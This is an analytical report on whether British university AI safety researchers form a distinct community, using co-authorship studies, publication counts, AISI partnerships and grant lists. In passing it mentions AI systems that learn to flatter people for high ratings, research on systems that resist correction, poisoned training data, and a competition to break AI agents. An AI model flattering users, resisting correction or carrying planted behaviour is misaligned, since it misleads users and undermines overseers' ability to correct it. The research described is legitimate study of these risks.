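# Whether the United Kingdom Has a Distinct Academic AI Safety Community

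## What the question means and what would answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, often with a focus on advanced general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The first British institutes with a standing interest in it opened at Oxford in 2005 and Cambridge in 2012, and the government opened its own in 2023. Researchers at many other universities now work on it too, including University College London (UCL), Imperial College London, King's College London, Edinburgh, Bristol, York and Southampton. It is disputed whether these people make up a distinct academic community or only happen to do related work in the same country.

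Part of the dispute is about what the words mean. If "safety" means protection against catastrophe from future systems, a university may have only two or three safety researchers, while a broader definition may include half its computer science department. "Community" can mean people who study the same thing or people who deal with one another. Whether a group is "distinct" depends on the comparison, since one that looks separate from Oxford may look much less separate from London or California.

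Published accounts of the field also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a single "epistemic community", meaning people with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter greatly) and the study of threats to human survival. They find its members in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. If they are right, a safety researcher in Bristol belongs to the same community as one in Berkeley. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) treats AI safety and AI ethics as two fields, and cites a finding that their researchers deal with each other in four ways: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical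 bridging. That suggests more than one community, perhaps within the same university. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article, puts the field's centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and describes research moving out of universities into companies and non-profits. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student at an American university, and most of Transformer's examples are also American, so neither account settles what happens at British universities such as York or Southampton.

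The answer matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a discipline affect who works with whom, which standards researchers apply to one another's work, and whom the public and politicians treat as experts. A funder who believes the UK has a nationwide community will expect to find independent people to do the research and review it. If the real ties all run to Oxford and London, that funder may be paying for a single network spread across several institutions.

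### Terms and organisations

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Many researchers would agree if asked, they say, but in practice often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, also supports a broad view, reporting that researchers study a wide range of risks across the whole life cycle of AI systems.

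AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery earned high ratings in training has an alignment problem. AI safety also covers more ordinary failures, such as a car's camera system misreading a road sign in snow.

Other British researchers work under different labels. Responsible AI is research and practice on fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI in use. Trustworthy AI is research on making systems reliable, explainable and verifiable enough for people to rely on them. AI assurance means producing structured evidence that a particular system is safe for a particular use. It comes from safety engineering, where the builders of aircraft and railways have long had to show regulators that their systems are safe.

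The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research. It moved to the Cabinet Office when the Prime Minister broke up the science department that had housed it, according to the government's July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

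UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public research funder, with £38.6 billion to spend between 2026 and 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*. Its engineering and physical sciences council, EPSRC, funds much of the country's computer science. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a separate public funder of high-risk research. Public money also funds centres for doctoral training (CDTs), which each train yearly groups of PhD students on one theme. The Russell Group (2023), an association of research-intensive universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge, counted eight of the twelve AI centres at its member universities.

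A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have London offices. Google DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in the country in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI arrived in mid-2023, its first expansion abroad according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each employed about 200 people in London, and OpenAI planned space for more than 500 and Anthropic for 800, as Eastern Eye reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Most of these employees were probably not researchers, since City AM had put OpenAI's London researchers at about 30 two months earlier. Meta, which also builds general-purpose models, leases space in the same district around King's Cross, according to NDTV's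 *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London*, and UCL's main campus is a short walk away.

### Why Oxford and Cambridge stand apart

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom to study large questions about humanity's prospects. It shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with an endowment of £10 million.

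The two universities therefore had years to gather staff and donors and develop a vocabulary before the government set up an institute for the subject. Their influence also reached abroad. Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined American student who joins a reading group and is given *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014 while he ran the Oxford institute. Anyone who finds AI safety researchers in Edinburgh or Southampton needs to ask how many of them came to the subject through the influence of these two universities.

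The early institutes explain much less about work that began elsewhere. Safety engineers at York took their methods from their own discipline, and Oxford has no special importance to them. Drawing the community's boundary around Oxford and Cambridge is therefore useful for alignment and catastrophic risk research, but doubtful for assurance.

### Five tests of a research community

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian Thomas Kuhn identified scientific communities by their subject matter, which he later called a "significant mistake". By 1977, as Forrester recounts in *On Kuhn's Case*, Kuhn was advising scholars to examine "patterns of education and communication" before asking about research problems. A list of every British academic whose papers mention AI safety would repeat the mistake, because it would not show whether any two people on it had met.

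Following Kuhn, we define a research community as a group whose members work together, share funders, train their successors, move between one another's institutions, and recognise a common name and purpose.

Joint papers are the clearest sign that researchers work together. A co-authorship network maps researchers as points and joint papers as the links between them. It leaves out people who exchange ideas without publishing together, in the informal circles that sociologists call invisible colleges. This matters in AI safety because, as Transformer reports, many alignment researchers gather on the web forum LessWrong, and some publish their findings first or mainly there.

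Shared funding is weak evidence of a community when the funder is as large as UKRI, which pays for both particle physics and medieval history. A shared programme is stronger evidence, though its theme matters. The Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI Hubs* lists six partner universities for EPSRC's Bristol-led hub on AI for collective intelligence, and neither Oxford nor Cambridge is among them. That hub's subject is not safety, however. UCL's hub on generative models does aim to make them more reliable and trustworthy, and it includes both Oxford and Cambridge.

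Coefficient Giving, a private American foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI, according to Transformer, which discloses that the foundation is its main funder. A British group that depends on these grants shares a funder with much of the field in California.

Training is better evidence of a UK academic community when it is clear where the students end up. A doctoral student from Edinburgh who becomes a lecturer in Southampton and takes on students there extends a community among UK universities, while one who learns the subject at a summer programme in London and stays has joined a community outside them. Universities can therefore supply people whom other organisations train as researchers. The outside programmes are popular. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with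 mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reports.

Career moves can be judged in much the same way, mainly by their direction. Regular moves both ways between York and Bristol would connect the two. If people leave both for London and seldom return, York and Bristol are supplying people to London, however many alumni they have.

A common name is the easiest of these things to find, but it is also easy to read too much into it. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, Mercedes Bunz of King's contrasted the government's 2023 summit and its talk of "long-term concerns" with other events about building responsible AI. Yet Responsible AI UK, a UKRI programme, presented a £1.8 million round of projects as a way to ensure that AI is safe, according to East Midlands Business Link's *Nottingham academics receive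 funding to help make AI safe to use*. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*, Ibrahim Habli of York, announcing a doctoral centre in safety assurance, said that engineers already had the methods for safety and "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". All of them care whether AI is safe, but Bunz was objecting to one idea of safety, and Habli's idea is decades older than the summit's.

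The lack of a British society or journal would be weak evidence either way. As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* called AI safety worldwide a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, only workshops at the large machine learning meetings.

### Distinct from whom

A group could pass all five tests and still be part of something larger. To be distinct, it must have stronger ties among its own members than to Oxford and Cambridge, London organisations and researchers abroad. The usual measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that stay inside one group, which is misleading unless used carefully.

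In an invented example, researchers at universities outside Oxford and Cambridge have 200 co-author links. Of these, 90 join colleagues at the same university, 20 join two different universities in the group, 35 go to Oxford or Cambridge, 25 to London organisations and 30 abroad. Homophily, the share of links that stay within the group, is 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent. This figure overstates the evidence for a community, because 90 of the 110 links show only that colleagues at the same university write papers together. Without those 90, the group keeps 20 links out of 110, or 18 per cent, while 32 per cent go to Oxford and Cambridge, 23 per cent to London and 27 per cent abroad.

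The shares of links also need correcting for group size, because most researchers live outside Britain and raw counts can make almost any British group look like a branch of something international. The correction is to divide each group's share of the links by its share of all possible partners. If the universities outside Oxford and Cambridge have 5 per cent of the world's researchers in the field, their 18 per cent of the links is 3.6 times what chance would give. If Oxford and Cambridge have 3 per cent, their 32 per cent is more than ten times chance. Researchers abroad, with 90 per cent of the people and 27 per cent of the links, have about 0.3 times what chance would give. On this measure, the invented group is distinct from foreign colleagues but not from Oxford and Cambridge. The raw shares still matter because they show where the work gets done, and a claim to distinctness that holds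 on only one of the two measures is weak.

UCL, Imperial and King's complicate the comparison because they are universities outside Oxford and Cambridge but are also close to AISI and the frontier labs. "London organisations" therefore has to mean AISI, the companies, the non-profits and the training programmes, but not the universities. Even then, dense ties among the three universities would show only that London has a cluster. The useful check is whether Edinburgh, Bristol, York and Southampton still have many ties with one another when those three are excluded.

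### Four possible answers

Academic AI safety researchers in the UK may form a separate community, or they may be an extension of a network centred on Oxford, Cambridge and London. They may instead belong to several communities that share little beyond the word "safety", or to the British branches of an international field. Each possibility would produce different evidence.

| Test | Separate community | Extension of the Oxford, Cambridge and London network | Several communities sharing a word | Branches of an international field |
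|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working together | Papers join one of these universities to another | Papers usually have a co-author at Oxford, Cambridge or a London organisation | Papers cluster by topic, with few links between clusters | Papers usually have a co-author abroad |
| Funders | Programmes that mainly serve these universities | The same grants as Oxford and Cambridge, often through joint bids | Different funders for each topic | Funders that back the same work in several countries |
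| Training | Students stay, or take posts at similar universities | Students go on to London programmes, Oxford or Cambridge | Each topic has its own courses and its own employers | Students join programmes that recruit worldwide |
| Movement | Staff move both ways among these universities | Staff move to Oxford, Cambridge, AISI or the London labs | Staff move, but stay within their topic | Staff move across borders |
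| Name and purpose | A name for the group itself | The vocabulary and priorities of the network's centre | One word with several meanings | The vocabulary and priorities of the field abroad |
| Distinctness | Holds against all three outside groups | Fails against Oxford, Cambridge and London | Holds, if at all, only inside a topic | Fails against researchers abroad |

Some evidence will fit two columns. The London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic belong to American companies, so a paper that a UCL professor writes with one of them fits both the London answer and the international one. *Academic Engagement*, a web page AISI published before it changed its name, gave three examples of joint work with academics, at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. The institute chose them for publicity and they are not a full count, but they are ambiguous in the same way, because they link a London body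 to one partner at Oxford and two in America. A researcher's other ties distinguish the two answers. Someone whose foreign co-authors all came through an Oxford supervisor or a London employer belongs in the second column, and someone who would have had them anyway belongs in the fourth.

Low figures in every row would mean that there is no community, only scattered individuals with a common interest. The answer could also differ between groups. Assurance researchers at York could have strong ties of their own while alignment researchers in Edinburgh depend on colleagues in Oxford and London. In that case, the third column would describe the country as a whole, and a different column would describe each group within it.

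## Who publishes with whom

Nobody appears to have published a co-authorship map of British AI safety researchers. The closest studies sort papers and authors into safety and ethics, and the available counts by country don't show who worked with whom. These sources can still show how far the field splits by topic and roughly how much British work comes from outside Oxford and Cambridge.

### How a co-authorship study works

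An analyst chooses a set of papers, such as everything that appeared at certain conferences over five years, and draws the co-authorship network from them. The analyst then labels each author by subject, university or country and calculates the homophily, here the share of links between people with the same label.

Measured homophily has to be compared with what chance would produce. If nine in ten authors have the same label, 82 per cent of links will join people with matching labels even when everyone picks co-authors at random (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Analysts therefore keep the links fixed, shuffle the labels hundreds of times, and check whether the real figure is higher than the shuffled ones. A second check keeps each author's number of links the same but picks their co-authors at random.

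Two decisions about how to count co-author links can distort the result. The first is how much weight to give each link. If every pair of co-authors gets a link, a paper with three authors produces three links and a paper with 24 produces 276, so one long author list can outweigh ninety three-author papers unless its links are given less weight. The second is whether to assign a link to the university where an author wrote the paper or the one where they work now.

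### Safety and ethics as two networks

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separately safety and ethics researchers work. Both authors are at American universities, Roytburg at Carnegie Mellon and Miller at Emory. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics, safety or security. The sample lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, because those proceedings were not yet out. It also excludes preprints, which are not peer reviewed and often reappear later as conference papers.

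They first narrowed the collection to the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword from the lists they had written, which had 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose titles and abstracts showed that their main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords also determined each paper's label: pure safety if it matched only safety words (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it matched only ethics words (2,959), and mixed otherwise (609). Roytburg and Miller pooled each author's papers to get a score, then dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors in the network. They argue that with one-paper authors included, the network was too sparse to analyse, and homophily would have depended on how many such authors each side had.

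In the network that remained, 83.1 per cent of links stayed inside safety or inside ethics. The share was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. Both random checks gave significantly lower values. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the overall share rose to 90.7 per cent, so those authors held many of the links between the two fields. They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and recommend shared benchmarks, conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and methods that draw on both fields.

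The 83.1 per cent figure seems to describe a network with only two groups, safety and ethics, although 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. If safety authors have 100 links with each other, and these are 73.5 per cent of all their links, they have another 36 with ethics authors. If 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links are internal, ethics authors have 77 links with each other. That makes 177 internal links out of 213, or 83.1 per cent, with no third group included. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably either left out the mixed authors or counted each one on the side they leaned towards. Leaving them out would remove about half the authors, including those most likely to work across the two fields. Counting them by their lean would make the figure sounder, but it would no longer describe people who work "exclusively" on one subject, as Roytburg and Miller put it.

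By the same calculation, about half of all links in a two-camp network with these proportions would fall within a camp if the labels made no difference. The observed share is therefore around 30 percentage points above chance, which is still a large excess.

Their evidence on go-betweens is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random still gave 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific people who sit on most paths in the network, whatever anyone works on. The evidence on distances is also weak. Within five links, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against 23.6 per cent of safety pairs and 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly closer to safety researchers than to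 one another, and by seven links the difference between mixed pairs and same-subject pairs was no longer statistically significant.

The labels are rough. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keyword step wrongly accepted 41.3 per cent of papers on the safety side and 56 per cent on the ethics side. The language model corrected much of this, and its decisions matched those of the two human checkers in 109 and 113 of 120 cases. But it was used only to filter papers, and keyword counts still determined whether a paper was labelled safety or ethics.

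This matters for Britain because "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are both on the ethics list, while "formal verification" and "AI robustness" are on the safety list. A British group that proves mathematical properties of neural networks and calls the work "trustworthy AI" would be classified as mixed, or as ethics if the abstract used only that label. The language model was also told to exclude papers that apply AI to another field and papers on ordinary software engineering. Much of AI assurance could be excluded on either ground because it focuses on one system in one use.

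Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with only one paper, which removed 78 per cent of the people in their data. That is reasonable in a study of two established fields, but it would be a poor choice for a study of British universities. It would exclude a lecturer in Southampton with one safety paper and a doctoral student in Edinburgh with a first publication, and a young community might consist mostly of people like them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results may represent newcomers less well, and that a sample of conference papers leaves out journal articles and company reports.

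### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the same split through the content of papers. They collected all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, along with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered the safety papers by extending an earlier review with work from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

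A language model scored almost every paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how directly the paper took up the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high, which gives four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement (95.4% of papers) | Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers) |
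| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation (32 papers) | Critical bridging (59 papers) |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent), while safety papers were about twice as likely to present the two sets of concerns side by side. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

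The 95.4 per cent figure mostly shows that research papers are narrow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores only record that a paper did not address them. A paper on making image classifiers cope with blurred photographs has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, but it gets the same score as one that deliberately ignores the subject.

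The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

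Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most contact on value alignment, or whose values an AI system should follow. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, against about a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers dealt with robustness against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Both fields still worked on several of the same problems, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that researchers should build on these shared problems, for instance by agreeing on what a safety evaluation can prove. They don't address whether the two communities could be joined, because that would take fieldwork among the researchers.

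The earlier review they extended, their own *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 and followed citations from eleven influential papers. Two rounds of reading narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383, which were sorted into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where systems fail when data are messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on systems that resist correction and on threats to human survival. From this, the review concluded that AI safety grows out of older safety engineering and should not be defined by existential risk.

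Part of that conclusion follows from the search terms. The database search, which supplied 2,666 of the 2,783 candidates, looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians commonly use "robust" for methods that tolerate messy data, so a search that includes it will find plenty of work on noise. The rules also excluded papers whose results applied only to a very particular use, so this review, like *Mind the Gap!*, probably undercounts assurance. The search also left out the forums where many alignment researchers publish first. Still, the review shows that a large body of technical safety work does not obviously draw on the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, and a British researcher could belong to that tradition without ever dealing with them.

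The pair's careers show why affiliations are hard to count. When they published *AI Safety for Everyone* in 2025, Gyevnár was at Edinburgh and Kasirzadeh at Carnegie Mellon, so the paper linked a British university outside Oxford and Cambridge to one abroad. By the 2026 study, Gyevnár was also at Carnegie Mellon, and Kasirzadeh had added a post at Google DeepMind in London. Labelling people by their latest employer would make the 2025 paper look like a collaboration within Carnegie Mellon. Using the affiliations on each paper would show a link abroad in 2025 and a link to a London lab in 2026. Edinburgh is the only British university listed as an affiliation on the three studies, and UKRI supported Gyevnár's part of both papers.

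All three studies divide the field by subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded the authors' affiliations for the 2025 review but published no breakdown by country. They have since released the annotated data for the later study, so another researcher could add country labels and map co-authorship in the UK.

### Counting British output

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts articles by country and by organisation. In *AI safety*, its set of tables for 2019 to 2024, the United Kingdom ranks fourth by number of articles and third in a smaller table that appears to cover the most cited tenth of them.

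| Country | AI safety articles | Share of all | Most cited articles | Share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% |

British output grew by 119 per cent over the period, faster than American output (66 per cent) but much more slowly than Chinese output (365 per cent).

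No British organisation is among the ten with the most articles. Microsoft is tenth with 326, so no British university can have more than that, and Oxford and Cambridge can have at most 652 together. At least 1,819 of the 2,471 British articles, or 74 per cent, therefore had no author whom ETO placed at either university.

The ceiling is less useful for highly cited articles. The institution in tenth place had 73 of them, so Oxford and Cambridge could have contributed to as many as 146 of the 313 British ones, or 47 per cent. Oxford probably did contribute to many, since ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists it in the top ten for highly cited articles on slightly older data, from 2018 to 2023.

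ETO defines AI safety very broadly. It trained a model to pick out anything close to safety, security and related concerns, and it warns that the model makes mistakes and that the totals are estimates. The three-in-four figure therefore covers a field in which robustness and reliability probably make up more of the work than alignment. Some of the authors would also have worked at companies, hospitals or public laboratories. In the other direction, ETO's tables place each company in its home country, so a paper by Google DeepMind's London staff may count as American.

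Even with these reservations, the counts make it hard to claim that Oxford and Cambridge produce most British research on AI safety in the broad sense. They do not show whether researchers elsewhere know one another. The total would be the same if a hundred universities published 18 articles each with no shared authors, or if one close-knit group published all 1,800.

### Telling a community from a set of departments

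Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of authors at British universities outside Oxford and Cambridge has 200 co-authorship links. Of these, 50 are within the group, 30 are with Oxford and Cambridge, 40 are with AISI and the London labs, and 80 are with authors abroad.

A quarter of the group's 200 co-author links are internal, which is high for a group that would have only a small share of the field's authors. But 44 of these 50 links join people at the same university, and only 6 join people at different ones. Suppose that, for any author in the group, the group's other universities hold 4 per cent of the field's authors. If people chose co-authors without regard to where they worked, about 8 of the 200 links would run between different universities in the group, compared with the actual 6. Leaving out the 44 links between colleagues lowers the expected number to 4 per cent of 156,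 or about 6, which is the same as the actual number.

The group is a set of separate departments. Its members write papers with colleagues in their own departments and with people elsewhere, but they co-author with people at the group's other universities no more often than chance would predict.

When chance predicts 8 links, anything from about 3 to 13 is unremarkable, and the range is wider still because one paper with several authors adds several links at once. The 6 links between universities are therefore not evidence that the universities avoid one another. If 30 of the 50 internal links had joined different universities, that would have been almost four times the chance level and good evidence of a community, even though the homophily would still have been 25 per cent.

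The 30 links to Oxford and Cambridge suggest an extension of the Oxford, Cambridge and London network, since chance would give only 6 if the two universities have 3 per cent of the field's authors. The 80 links abroad are fewer than chance would give, as in the earlier invented example, because most of the field's authors work outside Britain.

### AISI and its co-authors

AISI publishes a good deal of research, and its joint papers would show which British universities work with it. It names some of its partners in its announcements but does not list authors there.

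UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at the largest machine learning conference. It described at least five as joint work and named the partner for two of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked on filtering harmful material out of training data, and Gray Swan AI, a security company, helped run a public competition to break AI agents. The other three were a review of 445 benchmarks, a checklist for testing agents and a benchmark for insecure code. The post doesn't name the partners for these, and any of them could be university researchers.

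A larger sample gives a similar picture. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 74 posts between February 2025 and late October 2026, each with a title and usually a one-line summary. The partners listed there include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, ElevenLabs and Irregular, as well as government bodies in the United States, Australia and Germany. No British university is listed, and the closest to one is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which worked with AISI and Anthropic on a study of poisoned training data.

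The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of evidence that AISI helps to produce, lists its contributors' affiliations. AISI staff served in the secretariat for the October and November 2025 updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Both updates and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) have the same four senior advisers from British institutions: Nick Jennings of Loughborough, Helen Margetts of Oxford, John McDermid of York, and Gopal Ramchurn, who is listed under Responsible AI UK, the UKRI programme.

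| AISI sample | Names counted | British universities | Other British research bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's NeurIPS post, ten papers | Partners | None | None |
| UK AISI's list of updates, 74 posts | Partners in titles and summaries | None | Alan Turing Institute |
| Three publications of the *International AI Safety Report*, October 2025 to February 2026 | Senior advisers | Loughborough, Oxford, York | Responsible AI UK |

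The first two rows are weak evidence that AISI rarely publishes with British universities. A press office has more reason to name Microsoft in a headline than a British lecturer, and neither row would show a university co-author on one of the papers. The papers' author lists, with the affiliation each person gave at the time, would settle the question.

The third row shows that people at York and Loughborough are close enough to AISI to advise on its best-known publication, while Cambridge has nobody on the list of advisers. But advising is a weak tie. The 2026 report has 24 senior advisers, and a network that treated them as co-authors would have 276 links between them, including one from York to Loughborough. That link would show that both men had advised on the same report, but it would look the same as a link between two people who had spent a year on an experiment together.

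## Who received the grants

A grant application names the people who plan to work together, often a year or more before their first joint paper, and the universities that employ them at the time. Lists of successful applications can therefore show links that a co-authorship map would miss or pick up late. But the lists include only the people a funder chose, and applicants describe their work to match what the funder is paying for.

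AISI has run at least three grant programmes. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants went to teams led from Britain, while the Challenge Fund and the much larger Alignment Project were open to applicants worldwide.

### Twenty grants for systemic safety

AISI announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. It argued in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. For instance, a fairly reliable chatbot could harm patients if hospital staff stopped checking what it wrote in patients' notes. AISI planned about 20 small exploratory grants and said it would invite bids for larger ones later.

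Applicants had to be in the UK, though their teams could include people abroad, according to Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, a notice for academics seeking funding. Applicants could come from any field, and AISI expected proposals from education, economics and safety science as well as computer science. British organisations lead all 20 winning projects because the rules required it, so this is not evidence of British strength in the subject.

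The scheme received more than 300 applications, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. EPSRC ran the assessment with Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business research. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, which a panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed. AISI picked 20, or about one in 15 applications. Each winner received up to £200,000 for about a year's work, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

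Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge led 13 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three and Cambridge led one, with Anglia Ruskin University as its partner. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute; Newton's Tree, a clinical AI company; and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

| Lead university | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry | None | Artificially generated training data for self-driving vehicles |
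| East Anglia | Sussex | Resilience and accountability in AI navigation |
| Edinburgh | None | AI guidance for investment strategies |
| Edinburgh | None | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| Glasgow | Edinburgh | Risks to society from AI in smart wearables |
| Imperial | None | Confidential and certified running of AI models |
| King's | Two robotics and shipping companies | Workforce skills for safe physical systems that use AI |
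| King's | None | Cooperation among generative AI agents |
| Leeds | None | Strategy and cooperation among AI agents in telecoms |
| Nottingham | None | Investigating and learning from AI safety incidents |
| Queen Mary | None | Skills at work to counter AI risks |
| Southampton | UCL and Queensland University of Technology | AI models that work out where a photograph was taken |
| Ulster | None | AI agents in judicial decisions |

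Universities led 17 of the awards, and 13 of those (76 per cent) went outside Oxford and Cambridge. Similarly, at least 74 per cent of British AI safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data had no Oxford or Cambridge author. The two figures are close partly by luck, since they count different things, but both are based on a broad definition of safety and show most of the work happening outside the two universities. Edinburgh takes part in three of the projects, as many as Oxford.

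York and Bristol are not on the list. York's absence is more surprising, because its safety engineers work on the kind of problem that AISI wanted to fund. They may have applied and been rejected, or they may already have had enough money. The list doesn't show which, so a university's absence is not good evidence that it lacks researchers.

### Who applied together

Only three of the 13 projects are collaborations between two universities in the group: East Anglia with Sussex, Glasgow with Edinburgh, and Southampton with UCL. Nine have no outside partner, and one, at King's, has two companies as partners.

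Thirteen universities lead or partner on these projects, and the awards connect three of the 78 possible pairs. Excluding the four London universities (Imperial, King's, Queen Mary and UCL) leaves nine, and the awards connect two of their 36 possible pairs. One of those two is Glasgow and Edinburgh, universities in neighbouring cities that have many reasons to work together besides AI.

Small grants discourage partnerships. A £200,000 grant can pay for one or two researchers for a year, and splitting it between two universities means two sets of contracts and overheads. The low number of joint awards might therefore be due more to the size of the grants than to researchers not knowing one another. A programme that offered each team several million pounds would be a fairer test.

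None of the 13 projects at these universities has a partner at Oxford or Cambridge, so the list gives little support to the idea that they are an extension of those two. Oxford's three projects have no British partners, though one has two partners in Montreal, McGill University and the AI institute Mila. The only award that links Oxford or Cambridge to another British university is Cambridge's with Anglia Ruskin, which also has a campus in Cambridge. Among these awards, the typical British recipient is a department working alone.

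### How far apart the subjects are

At Southampton, Shoaib Ehsan and his partners are studying models that can identify where an ordinary holiday photograph was taken. A stalker could use such a model to find a victim, and the project aims to measure and reduce that risk. At Ulster, John Keers and two colleagues are studying what happens when courts use AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial want to keep data confidential while an AI model is processing it. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is working out how organisations should investigate and learn from AI accidents, as airlines do after theirs.

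All four belong to AI safety in the broad sense. But the Imperial team and someone who studies courts would struggle to review each other's work. They have different journals and conferences, and probably different ideas of what counts as success. The 13 projects fall under at least five of the programme's seven areas, which was likely because the call was open to any field. AISI also presented the variety as a merit of its selection, so the grantees may have little in common partly because AISI chose for variety.

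Three of the projects address nearly the same question. Edinburgh is studying how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games, King's is studying whether groups of generative agents cooperate, and Leeds is studying cooperation among the agents that may come to run telecoms networks. The researchers applied separately, although they could easily have justified a joint bid. This is the best evidence in the list that no national community existed when they applied.

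The award list is not conclusive evidence that the Edinburgh, King's and Leeds teams had little contact with each other. Competing teams in physics or genetics often know one another well and still bid against each other, because two applications have a better chance than one. The list would look the same if the three teams had been reading each other's drafts for years.

### The Alignment Project

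AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project funds research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they may try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. This is a much narrower subject than systemic safety, and the grants are larger, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million in the first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

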